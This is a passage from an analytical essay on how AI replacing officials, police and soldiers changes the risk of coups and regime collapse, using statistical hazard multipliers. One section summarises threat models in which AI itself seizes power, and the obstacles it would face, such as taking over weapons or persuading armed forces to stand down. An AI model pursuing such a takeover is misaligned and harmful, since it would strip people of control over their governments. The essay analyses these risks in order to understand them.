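Given this much disagreement, reasonable multipliers for a substantial parallel force are about 1 for coup attempts and 0.5 for successful coups. The multiplier for regime breakdown by any route should be closer to 1, because preventing coups can create other dangers. Powell found that autocrats were more likely to face an insurgency when they counterbalanced heavily and faced a high risk of a coup. De Bruin adds in a 2020 book, reviewed in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, that coup attempts are more likely to become civil wars when the army has an armed rival. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 led to civil war.

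*The Myth of Coup-proofing* (Albrecht 2015) found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, and that sophisticated coup-proofing kept rulers in office longer. But their risk of falling to a coup at some point in those longer reigns remained high. A longer reign gives more years in which a coup can happen, so a hazard of 2% a year over 20 years carries about the same total risk, 33%, as a hazard of 4% a year over ten.

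### Coups before the new force is ready

Officers who see a rival force being built have a reason to attempt a coup before it can stop them. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. The plotter's decision rule predicts the same pattern for officers who are about to lose their jobs.

According to The Strategy Bridge, the risk depends on the type of force. New militias and intelligence services raised the chance of a coup attempt the next year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin also compared four governments. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and survived. The army overthrew Modibo Keita in Mali in 1968 after he created a popular militia, and Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 after he expanded a presidential guard.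 Ghana shows that a guard can provoke the army, even if guards do not do so on average.

Officers have also attempted coups when a ruler replaced people within the existing military. Daniel arap Moi of Kenya filled the armed forces with fellow Kalenjin, and in 1982 the air force, in which the Luo and Kikuyu still predominated, launched a bloody but unsuccessful coup. In Mauritania in 2008, the president dismissed the heads of every branch of the armed forces, and a coup followed.

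Rulers may create new forces because they already expect a coup, as with coup-proofing in general. De Bruin could not rule this out, so the true multiplier may be lower than the observed one. The finding is still a warning for any government that announces plans to replace its officers with machines. A military automation program would be visible for years in budgets and contracts.

A parallel force can lead to more coup attempts without leading to more successful coups. If it multiplies an attempt's chance of success by 0.52, attempts can rise by a factor of 1.9 before successful coups become more common, and if the multiplier is 0.29, they can rise by a factor of 3.5. The ruler does not have this margin while the new force is still untrained, which is when the extra attempts occur.

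De Bruin's findings apply less well to rich democracies. In *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), she says her data cover 110 countries over fifty years, but her book is about traditional military coups in places where norms against them are weaker than in the United States. It does not cover self-coups. A parallel force that protects an elected president from the army could also help him defy a court or legislature, so its multiplier for self-coups could be above one even if its multiplier for successful military coups is 0.5.

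### Foreign guards and Bahrain's police

Foreign recruits replace local soldiers or police more directly than a second domestic force does. They can still refuse orders, but they have less reason to because they have few relatives among the protesters and may lose their jobs and right of residence if the ruler falls.

Bahrain has relied heavily on such recruits. Its ruling family is Sunni, but most of its citizens are Shia. The government keeps Shia citizens out of most police and army posts and recruits Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. The people most likely to sympathize with an uprising therefore have almost no part in suppressing one, although Bahraini Sunnis and members of the ruling family remain in command.

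Mass protests began in Bahrain in February 2011, soon after Tunisia's president had fled and three days after Egypt's had resigned. The army had declined to save the president in both countries, but Bahrain's security forces stayed loyal. On 14 March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates entered Bahrain. Two days later, Bahraini forces cleared the main protest camp, and the monarchy survived.

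Bahrain's experience is consistent with the idea that foreign police protect a ruler, but it isn't enough to estimate a multiplier. Saudi help arrived at the decisive moment, and many Sunni citizens supported the monarchy, so it might have survived even with an ordinary police force.

Foreign guards have failed in other cases. Swiss Guards defended Louis XVI's palace in August 1792, but many French national guardsmen joined the crowd and the monarchy fell. Foreign guards can also seize power. In 861 Turkish guards murdered the Abbasid caliph al-Mutawakkil, and their commanders chose the caliphs for most of the next decade.

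### When soldiers refuse

If obedient substitutes make rulers safer, rulers should be in more danger when their existing forces refuse to obey. Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected.

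A strong link between defection and success does not mean that machines would make uprisings hopeless, because some campaigns win without any defections. Let q be the share of campaigns that see defections, s1 their success rate, and s0 the success rate of the rest. If defection became impossible and nothing else changed, the multiplier for a campaign's chance of success would be

M = s0 / [q × s1 + (1 − q) × s0]

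The following two examples use invented numbers that match the overall success rate of 53%. If 40% of campaigns see defections, and the success rates are 85% with defections and 32% without, the multiplier is 0.6. If half of campaigns see defections, and the success rates are 96% and 10%, the multiplier is 0.19. The odds ratios are 12 and 216, so a study could report a large odds ratio for defection even if removing defection only cut the success rate from 53% to 32%.

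The true effect of preventing defection could be weaker still. Soldiers often join the side they expect to win, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. But people who know that the security forces will never defect may not start a campaign at all. That would lower the hazard of a successful uprising without changing the success rate of the campaigns that take place.

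If 47% of nonviolent campaigns fail anyway, the failure of Bahrain's uprising is weak evidence that foreign police caused it to fail. Even for a theory in which foreign police guarantee a ruler's survival, the failure raises the odds by only a factor of 1/0.47, or about 2.

The success rates are disputed. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, argued that the list omits some campaigns and counts others as nonviolent although protesters rioted or fought the police. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, a multiplier of at most 0.64 relative to the earlier 53%. The decline came as governments adopted digital surveillance, but Chenoweth also pointed to changes in the movements, which had become smaller on average and relied more on street protests than on strikes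 and other noncooperation.

### Surveillance and digital repression

Digital surveillance replaces some of the informers and police officers who watch the population, but a government still needs people to make arrests. Surveillance can also help the government stop a protest before soldiers have to decide whether to shoot.

The best evidence on AI comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local government purchases of facial recognition with data on unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests, so a simple comparison would make it look as if cameras caused unrest. To avoid this problem, the study used the weather, since more people protest on pleasant days. Good weather led to fewer protests in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less, which suggests that the technology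 suppressed them. But the study measures local protests under a single regime that never came close to falling, so it can't show how much surveillance changes the hazard of regime breakdown.

*The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) found that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. This comparison can't separate the effect of the technology from the strength of the states that could afford it.

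*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), a related paper by the same three researchers, found that governments that increased digital repression also used more torture and killing. These governments used surveillance to identify targets but still relied on police to act against them. The finding is therefore a poor guide to machines that could carry out the violence themselves, but it may be more useful for the next few years, when governments are likely to automate surveillance before fighting.

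### Comparing the estimates

The table lists the multipliers, with a judgment of how well each study's design separates cause from correlation. Several of the multipliers for parallel forces and defection apply to the chance that an attempt or campaign succeeds, not to the hazard.

| Substitute | Group replaced | Event | Multiplier | Quality of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | Taxpayers, many workers | Autocrat loses office | Below 1, size disputed | Fair: the timing of giant discoveries is partly chance |
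| Aid and remittances | Taxpayers | Autocratic government or regime falls | Below 1 | Fair: uses changes in the oil price, but remittances also fund protest |
| Parallel forces | Part of the army | Coup attempt | About 1, or U-shaped | Weak: studies conflict, and threatened rulers build more forces |
| Parallel forces | Part of the army | Success of an attempt | 0.29 to 0.69 | Fair: Powell and De Bruin agree, Böhmelt and Pilster do not |
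| Broad coup-proofing, one point on Jin's index | Officers in politics and security | Coup attempt | 0.65 | Fair: also holds within countries |
| New militia or intelligence service | Part of the army | Coup attempt in the next year | Above 1 | Weak: rulers may create it because they expect a coup |
| Foreign police | Bahrain's Shia citizens | Successful uprising | No estimate | Very weak: one case, with Saudi intervention |
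| Force that cannot defect | Soldiers and police | Success of a nonviolent campaign | 0.19 to 0.6 | Illustration only: invented defection rates |
| Facial recognition | Informers, some police | Local protest | Below 1 | Good for protests, but no evidence on regime breakdown |

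## How far AI has replaced officials, police and soldiers

As of late 2026, AI has freed rulers from only some of the people they depend on, as oil money, rival guards and cameras did before it. Many governments use AI to watch citizens and handle paperwork, but people still make arrests and launch drones. A hazard multiplier for lost dependence should count only the cases where AI already lets a government carry on when people refuse to cooperate. Announcing plans to automate half of a government's work does not change the hazard much by itself, except perhaps by alarming the people who would be replaced.

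### Watching subordinates and replacing them

Dictators need capable subordinates, but the most capable are also the best placed to overthrow them. Many dictators therefore appoint loyal but mediocre people, and the state governs badly. In *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that AI gives rulers two ways to avoid this trade-off. They can monitor their subordinates more closely or replace them.

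*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) gives China's Zero Trust system as an example of monitoring. The system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Such software can detect a change in an official's spending without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. But local governments could not tolerate so much exposure and began to roll the system back in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. Those officials could resist because the state still needed them to do their jobs. Since the rollback began seven years ago and involved older technology, it is weak evidence about what officials could block today.

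AI monitoring can also stop officials from refusing orders without replacing any of them. Civil servants can slow down or leak an abusive order partly because politicians can't see everything they do. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI is closing this gap, because it can merge and analyze personnel records once kept in separate systems. Leaders can then find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Forecasters who only count the jobs AI has taken over would miss this effect.

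Replacement goes further because it leaves nobody in the job to refuse. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and that they need no salary and won't be arrested. Such anchors also won't protest on air, as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

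### Government offices

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan for replacing officials. On 23 April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of the government's sectors, services and operations would run on "agentic AI", meaning software that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is no longer a tool" because it analyzes, decides and executes.

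Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes deployment "across 50% of government sectors", a target that a ministry could meet while keeping all its staff. According to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026), the government will grade federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI. That rewards them for installing agents, whether or not the government then depends less on officials' cooperation. The government also expects to train all federal employees, which suggests it plans to keep many of them.

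Officials were still describing the 50% as a goal the following month. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* says the project "aims to transform" half of government. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the minister in charge presented the strategy to more than 400 senior officials on 20 May. The deadline is April 2028. A better measure of replacement would be how many permits, payments and inspections agents complete without an official's approval, and whether the service could continue if the officials walked out.

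Russia has gone less far, even in its stated plans. Its digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In the remark that Gunitsky quotes, he gave no program or date for doing so.

Courts have used AI in a more limited way. According to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a Colombian judge publicly used AI to help with a ruling in 2023, and the American judge Kevin Newsom began asking it about the plain meaning of words in statutes a year later. Both judges still decided their own cases, so a ruler who wanted a particular verdict would have needed their cooperation.

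Once AI agents run an office, a new leader could change its behavior very quickly. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), written when Donald Trump's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting the US civil service, points out that changing the rules an AI follows is much easier than replacing tens of thousands of officials. Today a president attempting a self-coup must persuade or dismiss officials department by department, which gives courts and opponents time to respond. If those departments were automated, a president with the right credentials might be able to redirect them in an afternoon.

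### Police and surveillance

AI has spread furthest in surveillance. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that China's censors also rely on AI systems. In Russia, the police first used facial recognition to identify people who had joined protests. The Signal (2023) reported that after the invasion of Ukraine, the police began to intercept protesters on their way to demonstrations, and later to detain opponents of the Kremlin whenever they wanted.

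In each case, police officers still had to detain the people the software found. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that such enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. If a crowd forms despite the surveillance, the ruler needs as many willing officers as before.

Surveillance can even give police more work. A system that predicts who is dangerous must raise an alarm above some threshold score. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes how a low threshold sweeps up harmless people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. In an invented example, 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults are organizing against the government. A low threshold that catches 90% of the organizers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces about 101,000 names, only 900 of them organizers. If an officer can question five people a day, checking them all takes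 about 20,000 days of police work. A higher threshold that catches half of the organizers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else produces about 1,500 names and takes about 300 days, but leaves 500 organizers free. The problem arises whenever real opponents are rare.

Citizens have gained from AI too. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) write in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but that activists also use it to organize and hold governments accountable, and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. AI therefore suppresses uprisings less than one would expect from the new police tools alone.

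### Commanders and combat

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has strong reasons to want machines that can do his generals' work. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top generals with substantial operational experience. Their removal left the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with only two of its seven members, Xi and a career discipline inspector. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent holders. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and concluded that the leadership may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

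The Chinese army's official position is that AI may not take over command. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published in the military's newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles stating that a human commander makes the final decision in AI-supported operations, or bears responsibility for that decision, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. There was almost no support for replacing commanders. The usual argument is the professional one that a machine can't bear responsibility for war.

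Such articles increased partly because the newspaper was writing much more about AI. Its articles on AI grew from 967 to 2,513, while the share defending human command rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Lim also cautions that the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, so its articles show what the institution has authorized, not what officers privately believe. An earlier news story by Chen, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, fits the official position. It reports that researchers kept a virtual commander inside a laboratory at a Chinese military college, and that China forbids AI to lead its forces.

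Xi could impose the machines anyway, but Lim thinks false data would hamper them. Planning software relies on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to falsify them. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against fabricated training results. The newspaper mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025, but never connected the purges to the quality of the data that military AI would use. Systems that work from sensors, such as those for targeting or tracking submarines, have much less of this problem. For planning, however, Xi would still depend on honest reports from the subordinates of the generals he dismisses.

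American forces are also a long way from full automation. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, notes that the US military has more than 2 million troops, some 750 overseas bases and millions of small arms. People operate most of its equipment, which generally has no internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

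Drones that use AI still need people to launch them. Somebody has to switch on a small drone by hand, and crews load larger ones onto catapults. Most also have human pilots, with software that helps only with narrow parts of the mission. Each of these people could refuse to take part in a coup, although a drone unit needs fewer people than an infantry battalion with the same firepower.

Air power also has limits against a whole country. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic bombing failed in the war on Iran even with AI's help. A self-coup is easier than defeating a foreign state, but the ruler must still occupy buildings and keep services running after the first strike.

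### The wider workforce

Rulers also depend on people outside government and the army. In Germany in 1920, for example, a general strike defeated Wolfgang Kapp's coup. AI has barely reduced this dependence so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is well under 1% of the country's jobs. The count excludes positions that companies left empty, but HRD America reported an unemployment rate of only 4.0% in November 2026.

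Which jobs AI replaces may matter more than how many. Strikes by electricity workers or truck drivers can stop an economy within days, whereas a government could withstand a strike by advertising designers. AI that writes marketing copy does almost nothing to help a ruler when electricity workers or truck drivers strike.

### How soon machines could do the rest

People who expect rapid replacement point to competition between states. According to a scenario in Small Wars Journal, military systems must be ready to defend themselves without human authorization, because otherwise a country could lose the first decisive battles before its president made a decision. Once one army removes people from the decision, its rivals have a reason to do the same. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, expects AI companies to hand over more and more work to agents, until governments and militaries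 may depend on them completely.

Cotra is concerned that AI itself will seize power. Davidson and colleagues describe this threat as closely parallel to an AI-enabled coup. In both cases, someone builds superhuman AI and it takes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. Arguments about how soon machines could overpower an army are therefore also relevant to coups.

Steckler replies that militaries change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made mounted troops obsolete. Until 2019, the American system for commanding nuclear forces still relied on large floppy disks of a 1970s type. To take over, AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces to stand down. Steckler accepts that AI could overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them.

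That last step depends on whether the obstacles are independent. If five independent obstacles each have a 50% chance of being removed, the chance that all five are removed is about 3%. But if one breakthrough in AI would remove most of them together, the chance could be close to 50%.

Some of Steckler's obstacles also matter less for a coup, since a president does not have to break into military equipment and plotters do not have to defeat 2 million troops if they stay in their barracks. But the need for crews matters just as much, because anyone who must launch a drone can refuse.

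On present evidence, Steckler has the stronger argument about the next few years in the United States, because predictions of rapid replacement rely mostly on AI and robots that no army has yet fielded. A small, rich state could move faster, since its ruler might need to replace only a few thousand guards and police officers and could buy the equipment abroad.

### From soldiers to suppliers

A government that replaces people with AI starts to depend on whoever provides the AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an article from INSS, a US National Defense University institute, lists the new needs as trustworthy data, reliable models and resilient information infrastructure. Private companies control much of this. Even in China, companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the most advanced models, rather than the Communist Party or state agencies.

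An AI supplier can refuse a government's terms, as the American company Anthropic has shown. It sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

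According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The government was therefore treating the company much as a ruler treats a general who might disobey. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Courts can thus still protect a supplier that refuses, though the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

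One company's refusal does little to stop a government that can buy from another. If three suppliers could each do the job alone, and each independently has a 60% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is about 22%. Davidson and colleagues recommend having several independent suppliers as a safeguard. This works if a seizure of power would need all their systems at once, but if any one would be enough, having more suppliers makes it easier to find one that will comply.

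Most autocracies can't build advanced AI at home, so they will have to rent it. The UAE's largest AI project is a data center in Abu Dhabi, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Gunitsky concludes that the people guarding the monarchy's automated state would answer partly to the US government.

The US government can quickly cut off access to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models under an export-control order, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A state that had dismissed officials and given their essential work to those models would have had nobody to take over. Client regimes face a similar danger when they lose a patron, but a software supplier can withdraw in an hour, whereas Soviet troops took months to leave Afghanistan.

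Depending on foreigners also has advantages for a ruler, which is why rulers have long hired foreign guards. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company owned by the American security contractor Erik Prince half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign engineers, like Bahrain's foreign police, add a risk of outside pressure but may reduce the risk of a coup from within.

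### The engineers who remain

Residual dependence is a ruler's reliance on the people he still needs once AI does most of the work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people digital praetorians, after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and, in the second century, auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. The engineers who maintain a surveillance system influence which threats it flags and what the ruler sees, and their work is too technical for him to judge. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services for information. In a similar revolt against an automated government, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay alerts by a few hours.

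Russia has treated computer specialists as hard to replace. When they began leaving in 2022, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. Later that year it excused them from mobilization. Each system may need only a few engineers, but a government can't know in advance which ones, or train new ones quickly, so it has to keep many more of them content.

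An individual's refusal matters more in a small group than in a large one. Suppose an office with 10,000 clerks stops working only if 3,000 of them refuse. That is likely only when many clerks share a grievance or a moral objection. If 20 engineers run the office's AI instead, and any two of them can stop it or hand control of it to someone else, a bribe or a private grudge could be enough.

The table gives the chance that enough of the 20 engineers are willing to help a challenger in a given year, if each has the same independent chance of being willing.

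| Engineers needed | If each has a 2% chance | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 64% |
| 2 | 6% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 8% |

The ruler can therefore lower the risk considerably by requiring two or three people to approve any important change. The rule protects him less if the engineers are friends or share a grievance, because their decisions are then not independent. He can also afford to pay a small group well. Ten thousand clerks at $20,000 a year cost $200 million, while 20 engineers at $1 million each cost $20 million. But a challenger needs to outbid him for only two or three of them, and can promise them a share of power as well as money.

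A small, well-paid staff is also a weaker safeguard for everyone else. When thousands of police officers must carry out an order to shoot, the ruler has to worry about how ordinary people will judge it. But he can choose 20 engineers for their loyalty and keep them far from the street. Gunitsky met a prominent AI researcher who expects AI systems to run themselves soon, without any such staff. Power would then rest with whoever holds the credentials to give the systems orders.

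## Whether a constant multiplier fits

Automation will reach different armies and ministries at different times, and control of it may fall to a president in one country and to engineers or a foreign supplier in another. A forecaster who multiplies a historical coup rate by 5 uses one number for all these cases. This assumes that the multiplier stays the same over time, is the same for every state, multiplies with other risk factors such as defeat in war, and applies at any baseline hazard. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

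### The multiplier over time

Automation, like the creation of a rival militia, may provoke officers to attempt a coup before machines replace them but make a coup less likely afterward. Statisticians call this pattern crossing hazards, because the hazard curves of states with and without the factor cross.

Suppose the multiplier for coup attempts is 3 during the first two years of an automation program and 0.2 from then on. Over ten years it averages (2 × 3 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.76. With a baseline of 4% a year, the forecast changes with the period it covers:

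| Years since the program began | Average multiplier | Chance of an attempt with automation | Without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 21% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 23% | 18% |
| 7 | 1.0 | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 26% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.48 | 32% | 55% |

Automation makes an attempt more likely over any period shorter than seven years and less likely over any longer one. The multiplier of 0.76 is correct only for a ten-year forecast. A forecaster who applied it to the first two years would estimate a 6% chance of an attempt, when the correct figure is 21%.

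A regression would not recover 0.76 either. If half of a group of states automated at once and a researcher recorded the time to each state's first coup attempt over ten years, a Cox model would give a multiplier of about 0.84. The model gives more weight to periods with many events, and a disproportionate number of attempts occur in the dangerous first two years.

Crossing hazards are well documented in medicine. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients waiting for a kidney. A transplant multiplied the risk of death by 2.8 in the first weeks and by 0.3 after a year or more, so the average alone would not be enough for deciding on the operation.

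Studies of leaders usually measure time in years in office, so a constant multiplier for defeat would mean that a lost war raises the danger by the same factor for a new leader as for one who has ruled for 20 years. The danger could still fade after the war, and Goemans assumed that it does so with each year. For AI, it is probably more useful to measure time from when a government commits itself to replacing people, since that is when officers start to worry.

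### How frailty hides a constant multiplier

Frailty is the statistical term for unmeasured differences that make some states more prone to an event than others. These differences can make a multiplier appear to fade even if it stays constant within each state.

Suppose half of all regimes have a breakdown hazard of 1% a year and the other half 9%, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. AI multiplies every regime's hazard by exactly 5, to 5% in the first group and 45% in the second. The table compares the regimes that have not broken down after a given number of years.

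| Year | Average hazard without AI | Average hazard with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 17.4% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 2.1 |

The ratio falls because AI removes the fragile regimes faster. After five years, fragile regimes make up 40% of the survivors without AI but only 12% with it, so the ratio compares a mixed group with a mostly sturdy one. It reaches its lowest point around year 11, then climbs back toward 5 as the fragile regimes disappear from the group without AI too.

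A forecaster who applies the 2.3 measured among survivors to a particular country will understate the effect, because the multiplier is 5 in every country. If she instead multiplies the average hazard of 5% by 5 and holds it there for ten years, she will predict that 92% of regimes fall, when the true figure is 69%. Her prediction is too high because the sturdy half of regimes has a hazard well below the average.

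The correction depends on how frailty varies across states, which nobody observes. Chiozza and Goemans multiply each country's hazard by an unmeasured number that they assume follows a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with mean 1 and variance θ. If regimes can fall only once and the baseline hazard h is constant, that assumption gives a ratio among survivors after t years of

M × (1 + θht) / (1 + θMht)

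where M is the true multiplier. The two-group example has a θ of 0.64. With the same θ, the same 5% average and the same multiplier of 5, the gamma formula gives a ratio of 3.2 after five years instead of 2.3.

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán drew wide attention to this problem in *The hazards of hazard ratios* (2010). His example was a trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. The drop could mean that the treatment became protective, or that the most susceptible women in the treated group had already fallen ill.

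Abrahamowicz and colleagues doubt that frailty could produce so large a change in that trial. They simulated trials with a hidden risk factor and a true treatment ratio of 2. When fewer than 15% of participants had the event, the average estimate for any year stayed above about 1.75, even when the hidden factor multiplied the hazard by 10. Only about 2% of the women in the hormone trial had the event. The late ratio of 0.70 was also imprecise, with an interval of 0.42 to 1.14.

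Frailty therefore distorts multipliers for fragile states much more than for stable ones. If the two hazards in the example were 0.02% and 0.18% instead of 1% and 9%, the ratio after five years would still be 4.9, because hardly any regimes would have fallen. But states probably differ more than patients do. Abrahamowicz and colleagues regard a hidden factor that multiplies the hazard by 15 or more as almost unheard of in epidemiology, whereas a state with a baseline hazard of 4% has 40 times the hazard of one at 0.1%. Researchers can measure only part of that gap through income and regime type.

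The distortion is also smaller for coup attempts than for regime breakdown. A fragile state that has one attempt can have another, so it stays in the data. If the researcher counts all attempts per year in each group, the ratio in the example remains 5.

### Tests for a changing multiplier

Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn (2001), in *Duration models and proportional hazards in political science*, warned that assuming proportional hazards, meaning a constant multiplier, gives biased coefficients and weaker significance tests if the multiplier changes over time. They illustrated the problem with data on international conflict since the Second World War.

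To check whether a multiplier is constant, researchers usually compare the characteristics of each regime that falls with a weighted average for all the regimes standing at that moment. Statisticians call the difference a Schoenfeld residual. If a factor's multiplier is constant, its residuals show no trend over time, so an upward or downward drift means the multiplier is changing.

Park and Hendry (2015) found in *Reassessing Schoenfeld Residual Tests of Proportional Hazards in Political Science Event History* that the test result can depend on how the researcher measures time. They created artificial datasets with multipliers that changed over time, so a good test should have detected the change in about 950 of every 1,000. Tests that used plain calendar time never reached that rate. When half of the cases were censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event occurred, almost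 every version of the test fell below it.

Park and Hendry also repeated the test on data from 19 published articles. In one, a study of government agendas in four European democracies, five of the 14 variables passed or failed depending on whether time was on a plain, logarithmic or other scale. Researchers often let their software choose the scale.

Software can also produce the opposite error. Metzger (2023), in *Implementation Matters*, found that a newer version of the test raises many false alarms when explanatory variables are correlated. In some simulations, it raised a false alarm for every dataset. Nearly 87% of the articles she checked had correlations large enough to cause concern.

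The data on defeat in war are consistent with a constant multiplier, but they are weak evidence for one. For forcible removal, Chiozza and Goemans found no significant trend in the multiplier for defeat over a leader's time in office. The p-value, which is the probability of a trend at least that strong if the multiplier were constant, was 0.42 with plain time and 0.62 with logarithmic time. But only 49 of their leaders lost a war, so the test could miss a considerable change in the multiplier. For defeat in a lesser crisis under mixed regimes, the result depended on the time scale, with a p-value of 0.02 for plain time and 0.41 for logarithmic time.

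Hernán and the statistician Mats Stensrud have argued that researchers should abandon such tests as pointless. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives a reason to agree. If a multiplier is constant within each risk group, it will generally not be constant in the population as a whole, so exact proportionality is unlikely. A forecaster learns more by asking how much the multiplier would have to change to alter her answer.

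### One number for every state

The United States and China lead the world in AI, but few if any of the events used to estimate the published multipliers happened there. If a researcher compares each country only with itself over time, countries that had no events drop out of the estimate.

An average multiplier can therefore be below 1 even when the hazard has risen in the states that matter most. For example, a sample might contain equal numbers of fragile states, with a baseline hazard of 4% a year, and stable states, with a baseline of 0.1%. If AI halves the hazard in the fragile states and multiplies it by 10 in the stable ones, the average hazard falls from 2.05% to 1.5%, a multiplier of 0.73. The average falls because the fragile states had almost all of the coups to begin with, and a researcher would conclude from it that AI makes coups rarer.

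Theory gives a reason to expect such differences. The multiplier from removing human refusal, 1 / (1 − b), would be the same everywhere only if refusal blocked the same share b of seizures everywhere. Two very different accounts of the United States fit a coup rate of 0.1% a year:

- Without refusal, someone would seize power at a rate of 1% a year, and refusal blocks 90% of these seizures. The multiplier is 10.
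- Hardly anyone wants to seize power, so the rate without refusal is only 0.125% a year and refusal blocks 20%. The multiplier is 1.25.

The history of American coups cannot distinguish between these accounts, because both predict the same rate. Estimates from other countries can distinguish between them only if refusal works there as it does in the United States. Even for defeat in war, which has happened many times, the estimates for presidential democracies are too imprecise to be much use.

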